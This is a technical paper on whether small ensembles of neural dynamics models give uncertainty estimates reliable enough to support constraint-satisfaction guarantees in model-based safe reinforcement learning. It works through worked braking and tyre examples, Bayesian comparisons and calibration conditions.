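# Deep ensembles as approximate posteriors for constraint satisfaction in model-based safe reinforcement learning

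## Constraints, learned dynamics and ensembles of neural networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm, such as collisions, below a limit. Trial and error conflicts with this requirement because the agent causes harm while learning to avoid it. Model-based methods partly solve this problem. The agent first learns a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and action, and tries out behaviour in the model before trying it in the world.

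A learned model makes errors, usually in unknown places. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of neural networks, called members, on the same task with different random initial weights or data samples. The ensemble's spread, $\sigma_n$, is the standard deviation of its members' mean predictions at a given state and action after $n$ rounds of data collection. Many algorithms penalise or forbid behaviour where the spread is large. Some have safety proofs that assume the spread, suitably scaled, bounds the model's error. It is much less clear whether the spread of a few neural networks justifies this assumption.

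### The constrained problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define it by a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, c, \gamma, \rho_0)$: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, a reward $r(s,a)$, a cost $c(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and a distribution of starting states. The next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t$, where $f$ is the unknown dynamics and $\omega_t$ is noise. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward, subject to

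$$J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big) \le d.$$

The number $d$ is the safety budget, and its meaning depends on the cost function. Wendl and colleagues also ran experiments on a real remote-controlled race car, where the cost of hitting an obstacle grows with the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash uses far more of the budget than a soft touch.

This constraint limits an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put its popularity down to mathematical convenience: expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two with a multiplier and optimise the sum. Engineers often want something else. A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode of $H$ steps,

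$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H\big) \le \xi,$$

and the strictest kind allows no violation in any state that the agent visits, with probability one.

The probability that an episode contains any violation is at most the expected number of violations, because every such episode contains at least one. An expected count of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. The inequality does not give an upper bound on the expected count from the probability, and it gives no useful bound on the probability once the permitted count reaches 1. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note for robots that a suitable cost function can make the expected-cost constraint imply the chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent.

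*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a small example to illustrate the difference between a hard cap on damage and a budget for expected damage. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under a hard cap of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with exactly 5 units of damage. Under an expected-damage budget of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. This policy also satisfies its constraint, since average damage is 5, but that probability implies that about a third of episodes exceed 5 units and roughly one in fifteen reaches 15 or more.

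Settings also differ in when the constraint must hold. It may apply only to the final policy at deployment, or to every policy the agent runs during learning. Standard algorithms guarantee neither. Wendl and colleagues require $J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d$ for the policy $\pi_n$ of every learning episode $n$. They tolerate poor reward in early episodes but not excess cost. The constraint limits expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the budget. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the strictest case, in which constraints must hold with probability one even during training.

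Guarantees during learning weaken as learning continues. Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee for a model-free method, but the failure probability the guarantee allows grows in proportion to the number of policy updates. At 0.1% per update, the allowed probability reaches 10% after 100 updates.

### What a model buys, and how optimisation spoils it

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, object to model-free methods because they must keep violating the constraint to gather the unsafe data they learn from. With a dynamics model, the agent can predict the states that would follow a candidate sequence of actions, add up their cost, and reject the sequence before executing it if the total is too high.

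This works best when engineers can specify the cost function in advance, for instance by assigning a cost to any joint angle past its limit. Liu and colleagues study the harder case in which the agent must also learn the cost from data. Their classifier needs examples of violations, so the model reduces the number of accidents, but the agent still needs some to learn from. Because violations are rare, a classifier that labels every state safe would score well on accuracy, so Liu and colleagues keep safe and unsafe data in separate buffers and control the ratio between them in training.

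Optimisation causes more serious trouble. Suppose that an agent considers 1,000 dangerous shortcuts, all faster than any safe route, and that its model wrongly predicts 1% of them to be safe, which is a low error rate by ordinary standards. The planner discards the 990 shortcuts that the model correctly predicts to be dangerous, then picks one of the other ten because it has a higher reward than any safe route. So although the model is wrong about only 1% of the shortcuts, it is wrong about every plan that the agent carries out. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it requires only a model with errors and a search for high predicted reward. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that can take a slow route past a fire or a fast route through it. A small prediction error can make the fast route look clear.

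An ensemble should help here, because a bad shortcut gets through only if several networks all predict that it is safe. If five networks each made mistakes on 1% of the bad shortcuts, independently of one another, all five would almost never be wrong about the same one. But the networks learn from the same environment and mostly the same data, so their mistakes are not independent, and how much protection remains has to be tested empirically.

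### How PETS builds its ensemble

Most methods in this area derive from probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling (PETS), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced for unconstrained control in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) builds directly on PETS. Liu and colleagues use its trajectory sampling method, and Wendl and colleagues use the same kind of ensemble.

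PETS starts with one trial under a random controller and records every transition: state, action, next state. Each network takes a state and an action as input. It has two sets of outputs, a mean $\mu_\theta(s,a)$ and a variance for each dimension of the state, which together define a Gaussian distribution over what happens next. (In practice the network predicts the change in the state, and the algorithm adds that change to the current state.) Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded transitions. For a single state dimension with predicted variance $v_\theta$, and leaving out constants, the loss is

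$$\sum_{i} \left( \frac{\big(\mu_\theta(s_i,a_i) - s_i'\big)^2}{v_\theta(s_i,a_i)} + \log v_\theta(s_i,a_i) \right).$$

The first term penalizes errors, but less where the predicted variance is large. The second term penalizes large variances, so the network can't lower its loss just by predicting a large variance everywhere. For one data point, the best variance is the squared error, and over many similar points it is close to the average squared error. In this way a network can learn that outcomes vary more on an icy stretch of road than on a dry one.

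No term in this loss controls the variance away from the training points. Chua and colleagues saw it occasionally collapse to zero or explode on unfamiliar inputs, so they kept it between the lowest and highest variances found in training. This keeps planning stable but adds no information about the unfamiliar region.

Each ensemble member gets its own dataset, which the algorithm draws at random with replacement from the recorded transitions until it is as large as the original. Some transitions appear several times, and usually more than a third do not appear at all. Other versions skip this resampling, such as the ensemble of Kim, Mun and colleagues in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023), whose members differ only in their random initial weights. Ensembles are small. Chua and colleagues found five members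 sufficient in all their experiments, and the PETS comparisons in *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) also use five.

PETS chooses actions with the cross-entropy method, which samples many candidate action sequences, scores each using the model, and resamples near the best ones. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. After each trial, it retrains the ensemble on all the data collected so far.

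Chua and colleagues measured performance by reward, and by that measure PETS worked very well. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization, two leading model-free algorithms. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all tasks but the simplest, single probabilistic networks and ensembles of plain networks came close behind, and a single plain network came last. None of the four tasks had a safety constraint. The results are evidence that ensembles help an agent learn quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether the spread is ever large enough to bound an error.

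### Two kinds of uncertainty, and five stopping distances

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment that no amount of data removes, such as gusts of wind or sensor noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. A probabilistic ensemble gives a number for each. If member $b$ of $B$ predicts mean $\mu_b$ and variance $v_b$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction is

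$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The second term is the square of the spread. The split is a mathematical identity about the networks' outputs, but calling the second term "epistemic" is an interpretation. This interpretation holds only to the extent that the members differ more where data are scarce, and it leads people to read the ensemble as a rough Bayesian posterior over possible dynamics.

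In a simple example, a car approaches an obstacle 21 metres ahead, and the agent predicts what would happen if it braked now. Each ensemble member outputs a single number, the stopping distance. Five members predict 18.2, 18.9, 19.3, 19.8 and 20.8 metres, with a mean of 19.4 metres. The deviations from the mean are −1.2, −0.5, −0.1, 0.4 and 1.4, and their squares add up to 3.82. Dividing this sum by 5 and taking the square root gives a spread of 0.87 metres, while dividing by 4 instead gives 0.98 metres.

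Dividing by 5 gives the variance of these five networks alone, and Liu and colleagues define their variance this way. Dividing by 4 is the usual correction when the five are treated as a sample from all the networks that the same training procedure could have produced. The choice would not matter with thousands of members, but with five it changes the spread by 12%, and any safety margin that is a multiple of the spread changes by the same proportion.

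If each member also predicted random variation with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, for example from patches of wet road, the total variance (with divisor 5) would be 0.36 + 0.76 = 1.12, a standard deviation of about 1.06 metres. More braking data could reduce the 0.76 but not the 0.36.

Some methods do not separate noise in the environment from uncertainty due to missing data. Kim and colleagues point out that drawing one random prediction from each ensemble member and taking the variance of the draws mixes the two. They consider this a mistake for exploration, because a robot looking for things to learn could not tell missing data from noise it cannot learn from. For deployment they use the mixture on purpose, because the robot should avoid ground with very erratic outcomes even where it has plenty of data. That seems right for a controller that only has to be cautious. A claim that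 a constraint holds needs the separation, because the noise belongs to the environment and counts towards the constraint's true violation rate, whereas the spread between members is supposed to cover errors in the model.

### Rolling the ensemble forward

Most plans run for many steps, so the algorithm has to feed its predictions back in as inputs. PETS starts with 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At every step, it samples each particle's next state from one ensemble member's Gaussian. The spread of the particles depends on how PETS assigns members to them.

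One option is to assign each particle to one ensemble member for the whole trajectory. Chua and colleagues argue that because the true dynamics do not change from step to step, the candidate model should not change either. Keeping the same member also separates the two kinds of uncertainty over a long horizon. The variance among particles that share a member is aleatoric, and the variance between the members' averages is epistemic. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the same scheme. Liu and colleagues also roll out each member separately, then use the worst member's cost at each step. That rule accepts the plan on the five stopping distances, with 0.2 metres to spare.

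The second option picks a random ensemble member for every particle at every step. The third uses the average prediction as the input to the next step. Chua and colleagues included this option as a baseline and warned that small biases can compound quickly over successive steps, with no indication of how inaccurate the estimate has become.

The three methods can produce very different spreads. Suppose each member is off by its own constant amount per step, the errors simply add up, and the standard deviation across members is 1 centimetre after one step. After 25 steps, trajectories that each keep a fixed member have a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. If a random member is drawn at each step, the errors partly cancel and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, to 5 centimetres. The averaged path has no spread, so an algorithm that uses it has to account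 for the spread separately. Wendl and colleagues do this by rolling out the mean model and adding a multiple of $\sigma_n$ to the predicted cost of every step.

In the PETS experiments, the choice of propagation scheme made only a minor difference to reward, but this is weak evidence that the choice matters little for safety. The reward score is an average over all the particles, whereas a chance constraint depends on the few that end up worst, which a narrower spread leaves out. The scheme also affects measured coverage, the fraction of true outcomes inside the predicted interval.

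## Whether an ensemble is a Bayesian posterior

Reading the spread as epistemic uncertainty treats the ensemble as a rough posterior. With a true posterior, Bayes' rule would give a probability that a policy is safe. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ of the dynamics model before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that each candidate model gives to the recorded transitions $\mathcal{D}$:

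$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_i p(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

Each $\theta$ defines a candidate environment $f_\theta$ in which a policy $\pi$ has a definite expected cost. The posterior probability that $\pi$ meets its constraint is the total probability of the candidates in which that cost stays within the safety budget:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(J_c(\pi, f_\theta) \le d \mid \mathcal{D}\big) = \int \mathbf{1}\{J_c(\pi, f_\theta) \le d\}\; p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, \mathrm{d}\theta.$$

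The expectation inside $J_c$ averages over aleatoric noise, and the integral averages over epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so an ensemble replaces it with a count over its $B$ members:

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{J_c(\pi, f_{\theta_b}) \le d\}.$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and five ensemble members predict expected costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18. The average is 8, which is within the budget, but one of the five members predicts a violation, so the estimated probability that the policy is safe is 80%.

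That 80% is a posterior probability only if training runs produce each kind of model in proportion to its posterior probability. If models in which the car skids have a posterior probability of 30%, about 30% of training runs must end in such a model. A count over five members also has a large sampling error. Adding members would reduce that error but would not correct a training procedure that samples from the wrong distribution.

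### The case for the Bayesian reading

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presents deep ensembles as a practical, non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian neural networks. Its method is close to the one in PETS, except that each network trains on the whole dataset because resampling made performance worse. The paper explains that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the class is true and uses the data to find it, whereas an ensemble combines several imperfect models into a better one.

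"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" mostly assessed the ensemble's total predictive variance. On a toy curve with 20 data points, the variance among networks that output only a point prediction measured uncertainty less well than a variance that the networks learned. A safety method that relies only on $\sigma_n$, the spread among the networks' predictions, therefore uses only part of what the paper tested.

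The Bayesian interpretation relies on the training loss having many minima. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, review evidence that a straight line between the weights of two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, and that networks with almost equal loss can compute very different functions. Networks trained from different random starts end up in different minima. Two ensemble members can therefore fit the same transitions but make different predictions about unfamiliar states, and estimating epistemic uncertainty requires this disagreement.

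According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that an ensemble approximates a Bayesian average because its members lie at several peaks of the posterior. Standard variational inference, the main low-compute alternative, usually fits a single bell-shaped distribution around one peak and misses the others. However, *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) points out that ensembles do not estimate the uncertainty around each peak.

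The most direct test is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges to the true posterior if it runs for long enough. The sampling ran on 512 specialised chips, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. The ensembles' predictions differed from those of the sampled posterior. They were about as close to it as those of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that needs less computation, and closer than those of standard variational inference.

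This is decent evidence that an ensemble is one of the better low-compute approximations. The evidence is weaker for dynamics models, because the performance comparisons with ensembles used image and text classifiers. The five regression datasets resemble dynamics learning more closely, but the baselines on them did not include ensembles.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that the posterior itself can do badly on unfamiliar inputs. When they blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, the sampled posterior was the least robust of the methods they compared. Ensembles consistently did better, and at high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network did. So a closer approximation to the posterior is not necessarily more reliable away from the data, at least with the simple Gaussian priors that researchers tend to use.

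### What the variance among members measures

Ensembles might score well on benchmarks for reasons other than Bayesian averaging. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of image classifiers, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on the larger ImageNet dataset, and compared the variance among members on familiar and shifted test images. The variance was higher on the shifted images, as the Bayesian reading predicts, but so was the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the variance was almost the same whether the images were familiar or shifted. They also found that a single larger network could reproduce the ensemble's benefits.

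I would be wrong to carry this over to dynamics models without a test.

Unlike a classifier's probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, the means predicted by an ensemble of dynamics models can differ by any amount. The variance that each PETS network predicts is also unreliable away from its training data, so a single larger network is not an obvious substitute for the ensemble.

Abe and colleagues also use an identity that applies directly to dynamics models. For members with predictions $\mu_b$, average $\bar\mu$ and true outcome $y$,

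$$(\bar\mu - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}(\mu_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}(\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The last term, the squared spread, is the amount by which the squared error of the mean is lower than the members' average squared error, whatever the true outcome is. In the earlier braking example, the mean prediction was 19.4 metres and the squared spread was 0.76. If the car needs 22 metres, and so hits the obstacle at 21, the members' average squared error is 7.52 and the squared error of their mean is 6.76. If it needs 19.4 metres, the two errors are 0.76 and 0. The difference is 0.76 both times. The spread alone therefore puts no limit on the error of the mean. Any limit requires a further assumption, such as that the members are samples from a suitable posterior.

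### Where training leaves the members

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, test that assumption mathematically. They treat both methods as a search for a distribution $Q$ over network weights that minimises

$$\int \ell(\theta)\, \mathrm{d}Q(\theta) + \lambda' D(Q, P),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution, $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$, and $\lambda'$ sets the strength of that second term. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) and $\lambda' = 1$, the solution is the Bayesian posterior with prior $P$. A plain ensemble corresponds to $\lambda' = 0$, so no prior enters the objective.

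Wild and colleagues prove that the probability that a member of a plain ensemble ends in a given minimum equals the share of random starts from which gradient descent leads there. If the loss has two minima and 70% of starts lead to the first, about 70% of the members will end there, even if the second fits the data far better. A posterior would weight the two regions by fit and prior probability. The proof assumes that the minima are countable, which is unrealistic for large networks, but the dependence on the starting distribution remains without that assumption. Adding members does not remove it either, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that deep ensembles do not converge to the true posterior even at infinite size.

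Adding suitable random noise and a prior term to the training updates makes an ensemble converge to the posterior. Wild and colleagues compared plain ensembles with this noisy version and a repulsive version, which also pushes members apart, on eight regression datasets. Plain ensembles had the best average score on three datasets, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two. They attribute this to real losses having far more minima than an ensemble has members. Each network settles near one minimum and rarely leaves it, so the theoretical advantage doesn't appear in a small ensemble.

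### A regression with one untested direction

A model with two weights is small enough to compare a plain ensemble with the exact posterior. Suppose that engineers measure how many metres a car's stopping distance exceeds its nominal value. Their model is

$$y = w_1 + w_2 x + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is 0 for the current tyres and 1 for a new make, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1 metre. All four tests used the current tyres, and the measured excess averaged zero. The prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

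In the exact posterior, the precision of $w_1$ (one divided by its variance) is 5, with 1 from the prior and 1 from each of the four tests, so the variance is 0.2. No test involved the new tyres, so $w_2$ keeps its prior variance of 1. The expected excess with the new tyres is $w_1 + w_2$, which has mean 0 and variance 1.2. The posterior probability that it is more than 1 metre is 18%.

A plain ensemble gives a very different result. Each member starts from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and minimises the squared error by gradient descent. Every member reaches $w_1 = 0$, the average of the measurements, so the ensemble has no variance in $w_1$. The loss does not depend on $w_2$, so gradient descent leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value, with a variance of 0.01. An excess of 1 metre is therefore ten standard deviations from the mean. Bootstrap resampling would add some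 variance to $w_1$ but none to $w_2$, because every resample contains only tests with the current tyres.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a small change to training fixes this in linear models with Gaussian noise. Each member draws its own weights $\tilde w$ from the prior and adds fresh noise to every target, which gives $\tilde y_i$. It then minimises

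$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - w_1 - w_2 x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\, \lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\tau^2$ the prior variance, both 1 here. The solution for the first weight is $w_1 = (\tilde y_1 + \tilde y_2 + \tilde y_3 + \tilde y_4 + \tilde w_1)/5$. Five independent random terms, each with variance 1, give it a variance of $5/25 = 0.2$. The solution for the second is $w_2 = \tilde w_2$, with variance 1. Both match the exact posterior.

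The table gives the results for a very large number of members. Weight decay is a common penalty that pulls every weight towards zero.

| Method | Variance of $w_1$ | Variance of $w_2$ | Probability of more than 1 metre excess with new tyres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.20 | 1.00 | 18% |
| Plain members, starting deviation 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | practically 0 |
| Plain members, starting deviation 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |
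| Plain members with weight decay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random priors, original targets | 0.04 | 1.00 | 16% |
| Random priors and noisy targets | 0.20 | 1.00 | 18% |

Plain members with a starting deviation of 1 come close to the right probability, but only because the starting distribution happens to equal the prior. Engineers normally choose starting weights to make training run smoothly, and have no reason to match them to their beliefs about new tyres.

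### The same mismatch in very wide networks

Real networks are not linear in their weights, but infinitely wide ones behave as if they were during training. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this limit to compare ensembles with Gaussian process posteriors, whose means and variances have closed forms. Let $f_0$ be the random function that a wide network computes before training. After training to convergence on inputs $X$ and targets $Y$ with squared error, the network computes

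$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The second term corrects the initial function so that it fits the data. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ determines how a correction at the training inputs changes the prediction at $x$. Another kernel, $K$, describes how the initial function's random values vary together. $f_\infty$ would be a posterior sample only if the two kernels were multiples of each other, and in general they are not. $\Theta$ equals $K$ plus contributions from all the layers before the last, so the initial function lacks some of the variance that a prior with kernel $\Theta$ would have.

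He et al. add the missing variance by giving each ensemble member a random function with kernel $\Theta - K$, which stays fixed while the rest of the network trains. In the infinite-width limit, the sum of the fixed and trained parts is an exact sample from the Gaussian process posterior with prior kernel $\Theta$.

They also prove that, at every input, the variance of a plain wide ensemble is at most that of this posterior and at least that of a second posterior, which has prior kernel $K$ and results from training only the last layer. So whether a plain ensemble is overconfident depends on which posterior it is compared with, and the theorem is no evidence that either prior describes a particular robot.

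In finite networks, the added function helped most when the test data differed from the training data. He et al. trained networks on flight delays from early 2008 and tested them on later flights. Their modified ensembles did slightly worse than plain ones when conditions had barely changed, but better as the shift grew. For networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on images of letters, the modification greatly reduced confident mistakes, but it made no clear difference for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers.

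### Random priors and repulsion in practice

Osband and colleagues' exact result also holds only for linear models, but their method is easy to apply to any network. Each member's output is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. The trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part wherever there are data. Elsewhere it need not, so the members' predictions can differ.

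Osband and colleagues designed random priors for exploration. If an agent has never received a reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, which leaves the agent no reason to try anything new. The same failure would be dangerous in a learned cost model, because if an agent has never crashed, all five members of its ensemble could predict zero cost everywhere, with zero spread, even at the edge of a cliff. Random priors make such agreement less likely, but they do not guarantee a spread as large as the error, and Osband and colleagues tested them on predictions of long-run reward rather than on dynamics models. In very wide networks, according to He and colleagues, ensembles with random priors still have no more variance than the posterior with kernel $\Theta$, because random priors do not supply the part missing from $K$.

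D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, change how the members train together. Their simplest update for the weights $\theta_i$ of member $i$, with step size $\eta$, is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta \left( \nabla_{\theta_i} \log p(\theta_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \frac{\sum_j \nabla_{\theta_i} k(\theta_i, \theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i, \theta_j)} \right),$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two members. The first term moves the member towards weights with high posterior probability. The second moves it away from members that are similar to it. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that this update approximates a steepest descent on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the ensemble to the posterior, and that it reaches the true posterior as the number of members goes to infinity. There is no corresponding guarantee for five.

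Repulsion between weights also has the problem that networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. On a one-dimensional regression task with two clusters of data, plain ensembles and those with repulsion between weights both missed the uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Repulsion between functions gave a result close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

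But the algorithm can compare functions only at a finite set of inputs, and D'Angelo and Fortuin use batches of training data. The repulsion therefore acts where fitting the data already makes the members agree, and how far it separates them elsewhere depends on how the networks generalise. This may partly explain the mixed results on images. With networks trained on pictures of clothing, repulsion between functions improved the detection of unfamiliar images. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, it improved detection based on differences between members, but plain ensembles did best when the score was the entropy of the averaged prediction. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes later methods that apply repulsion to other quantities, including internal features and input gradients.

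### Bayesian under which prior

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) revives the claim that plain ensembles are Bayesian. It argues that they perform exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that training implicitly learns from the data. That prior is a mixture of point masses, so it puts all its probability on individual networks.

This may well help explain why ensembles predict well, but it offers little support for a safety claim. In the braking example, a prior could give each of the five networks probability 1/5. If they fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves each with probability 1/5. All five predict a stopping distance below 21 metres. The posterior probability that the car's expected stopping distance is below 21 metres is therefore 100%, but only because the prior excluded every other network.

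A large dataset can make the posterior depend less on the prior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses a classical limit in which the posterior approaches a normal distribution as the number of data points $n$ grows. The covariance of that distribution is $\mathcal{I}^{-1}/n$, which does not involve the prior. Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much each data point reveals about the weights. The formula cannot be used in the tyre example, because the tests contain no information about $w_2$ and $\mathcal{I}$ therefore has no inverse. More tests with the current tyres would not change that.

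The exact posterior does not have this difficulty with $w_2$, but its distribution for $w_2$ is just the prior. With the same four tests but a prior standard deviation of 0.5 metres for each weight instead of 1, the posterior probability of more than 1 metre of excess with the new tyres would have been 5% instead of 18%.

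## What calibration a safety guarantee requires

Most safety proofs require only that the model's error be no larger than a known multiple of the ensemble's spread, and do not depend on a prior over network weights. Researchers call this bound on the error calibration, but they also use the word for several weaker properties that do not imply it.

### The well-calibrated condition

Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, state the condition for a model with mean prediction $\mu_n$ and spread $\sigma_n$. There must be numbers $\beta_n$ such that

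$$\mathbb{P}\Big(|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a \text{ and } n\Big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the inequality holds separately in each dimension of the state. A model that satisfies this is well-calibrated. Wendl and colleagues build their safety proof on the same condition, and it is also an assumption in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023). *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a version with sets, in which the model outputs a set of possible next states and the true next state must belong to it for every state and action.

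The failure probability $\delta$ applies to the whole learning run. With $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of runs produce models whose error stays within the bound everywhere, and the other runs may have no guarantee. This does not mean that a model's error may exceed the bound at 5% of states.

A bound that holds with probability 95% at each state and action separately is much weaker. Suppose the state space consists of 100 regions with independent errors, and the error in each region is within its bound with probability 95%. The probability that all 100 errors are within their bounds is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation equal to the spread, $\beta$ has to rise from 1.96 to about 3.5 for that probability to reach 95%.

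Errors at different inputs are usually related, which makes it easier for intervals to hold at all inputs at once. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) gives the extreme case of a straight line through the origin, $y = ax$ plus noise. A confidence interval for $a$ gives an interval for the true line at every $x$, and these intervals either all contain the true line or all miss it. A 95% probability of coverage at each input is therefore also a 95% probability of coverage at all inputs at once. But the 95% can't be checked on one dataset, because even a perfectly calibrated method covers the true line at either 100% of inputs or none.

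### Covering outcomes and covering the mean dynamics

Researchers usually test a model's calibration by recording new transitions and counting how many outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1, the next state falls below the model's predicted $p$-quantile with probability $p$. Because outcomes include noise, the test checks the noise estimate and the ensemble's spread together, but the well-calibrated condition concerns only $f$, the mean dynamics, and the proofs deal with noise separately.

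A model's intervals can contain outcomes about as often as they should even when its ensemble spread greatly understates the error in its mean prediction. Suppose noise moves a car by a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per step, and the model estimates this noise correctly. But its mean prediction is always 0.5 centimetres too far to the left, and its ensemble spread is only 0.1 centimetres. Intervals of two standard deviations, including the noise, contain about 93% of outcomes, against 95% for a perfect model. Intervals of two spreads around the mean prediction never contain the true mean. Over 25 steps, the error in the mean adds up to 12.5 centimetres, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only 5 centimetres.

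Nobody can measure coverage of $f$ directly on real data, because $f$ is unknown. Sluijterman and colleagues therefore recommend tests on simulated data, where the true function is known. They also point out that overestimating the noise can compensate for underestimating epistemic uncertainty, so the total uncertainty can be correct even when both estimates are wrong.

Calibrating each ensemble member separately does not calibrate the ensemble. Wu and Gales (2021) found in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that averaging calibrated classifiers makes the ensemble less confident and so miscalibrated. The identity that Abe and colleagues use gives a similar result for dynamics models. Suppose each member's predicted variance equals its average squared error. Averaging the members then lowers the squared error by the squared spread and raises the combined variance by the same amount,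 so the ensemble's predicted variance exceeds its squared error by twice the squared spread.

### Misses beside the obstacle

Suppose engineers test a model on 1,000 transitions, 950 from open track and 50 from beside an obstacle. Its prediction intervals contain the outcome in all 950 of the first group and in none of the 50. Average coverage is 95%, but the model is wrong every time an error could cause a crash. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

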